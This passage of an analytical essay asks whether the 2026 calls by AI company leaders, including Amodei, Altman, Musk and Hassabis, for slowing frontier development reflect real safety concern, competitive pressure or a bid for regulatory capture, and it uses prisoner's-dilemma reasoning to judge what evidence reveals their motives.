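The pressure they described comes from investors and China as well as from other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on the story investors were telling about AI, and that companies and policymakers feared losing the lead to China. A developer with no American rival would still have to satisfy investors and might still worry about Chinese laboratories. Executives who speak of "competition" may mean pressure from American rivals, investors or China.

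On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three other AI company leaders, Musk, Altman and Hassabis, had supported him within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

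They had other reasons to speak. Congressional elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and Berkowitz thought that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

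Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a race to the bottom was a real danger but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown could protect its lead. This is a fair reason for suspicion, although it applies less to Altman and Musk, whose companies were trying to catch up. However, they might have hoped a slowdown would give them time to catch up.

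David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favoured them. This test would not distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slowed down. A company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would therefore keep racing and ask for common rules, as would a company that only wanted to look responsible. Anthropic had already argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would merely change who was in the lead, according to Quartz (2026).

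A company's conduct when competitive pressure eases is more informative. If rivals keep it from being careful, it should become more careful once it has a clear lead or once others accept the same limits. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview partly passes this test. The test will be harder if auditors confirm that rivals have adequate safeguards, because Anthropic would then lose its main public reason for not promising more.

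Private messages written before a decision deserve more weight than public explanations given after it. In March 2023, Schillace told his Microsoft colleagues that the first company to introduce a product wins. He was trying to make them hurry, not responding to critics. Kaplan was defending a decision Anthropic had already made when he told TIME that competitors were "blazing ahead." He may have been just as sincere, but Anthropic had reason to give this explanation whether or not competition was the real cause.
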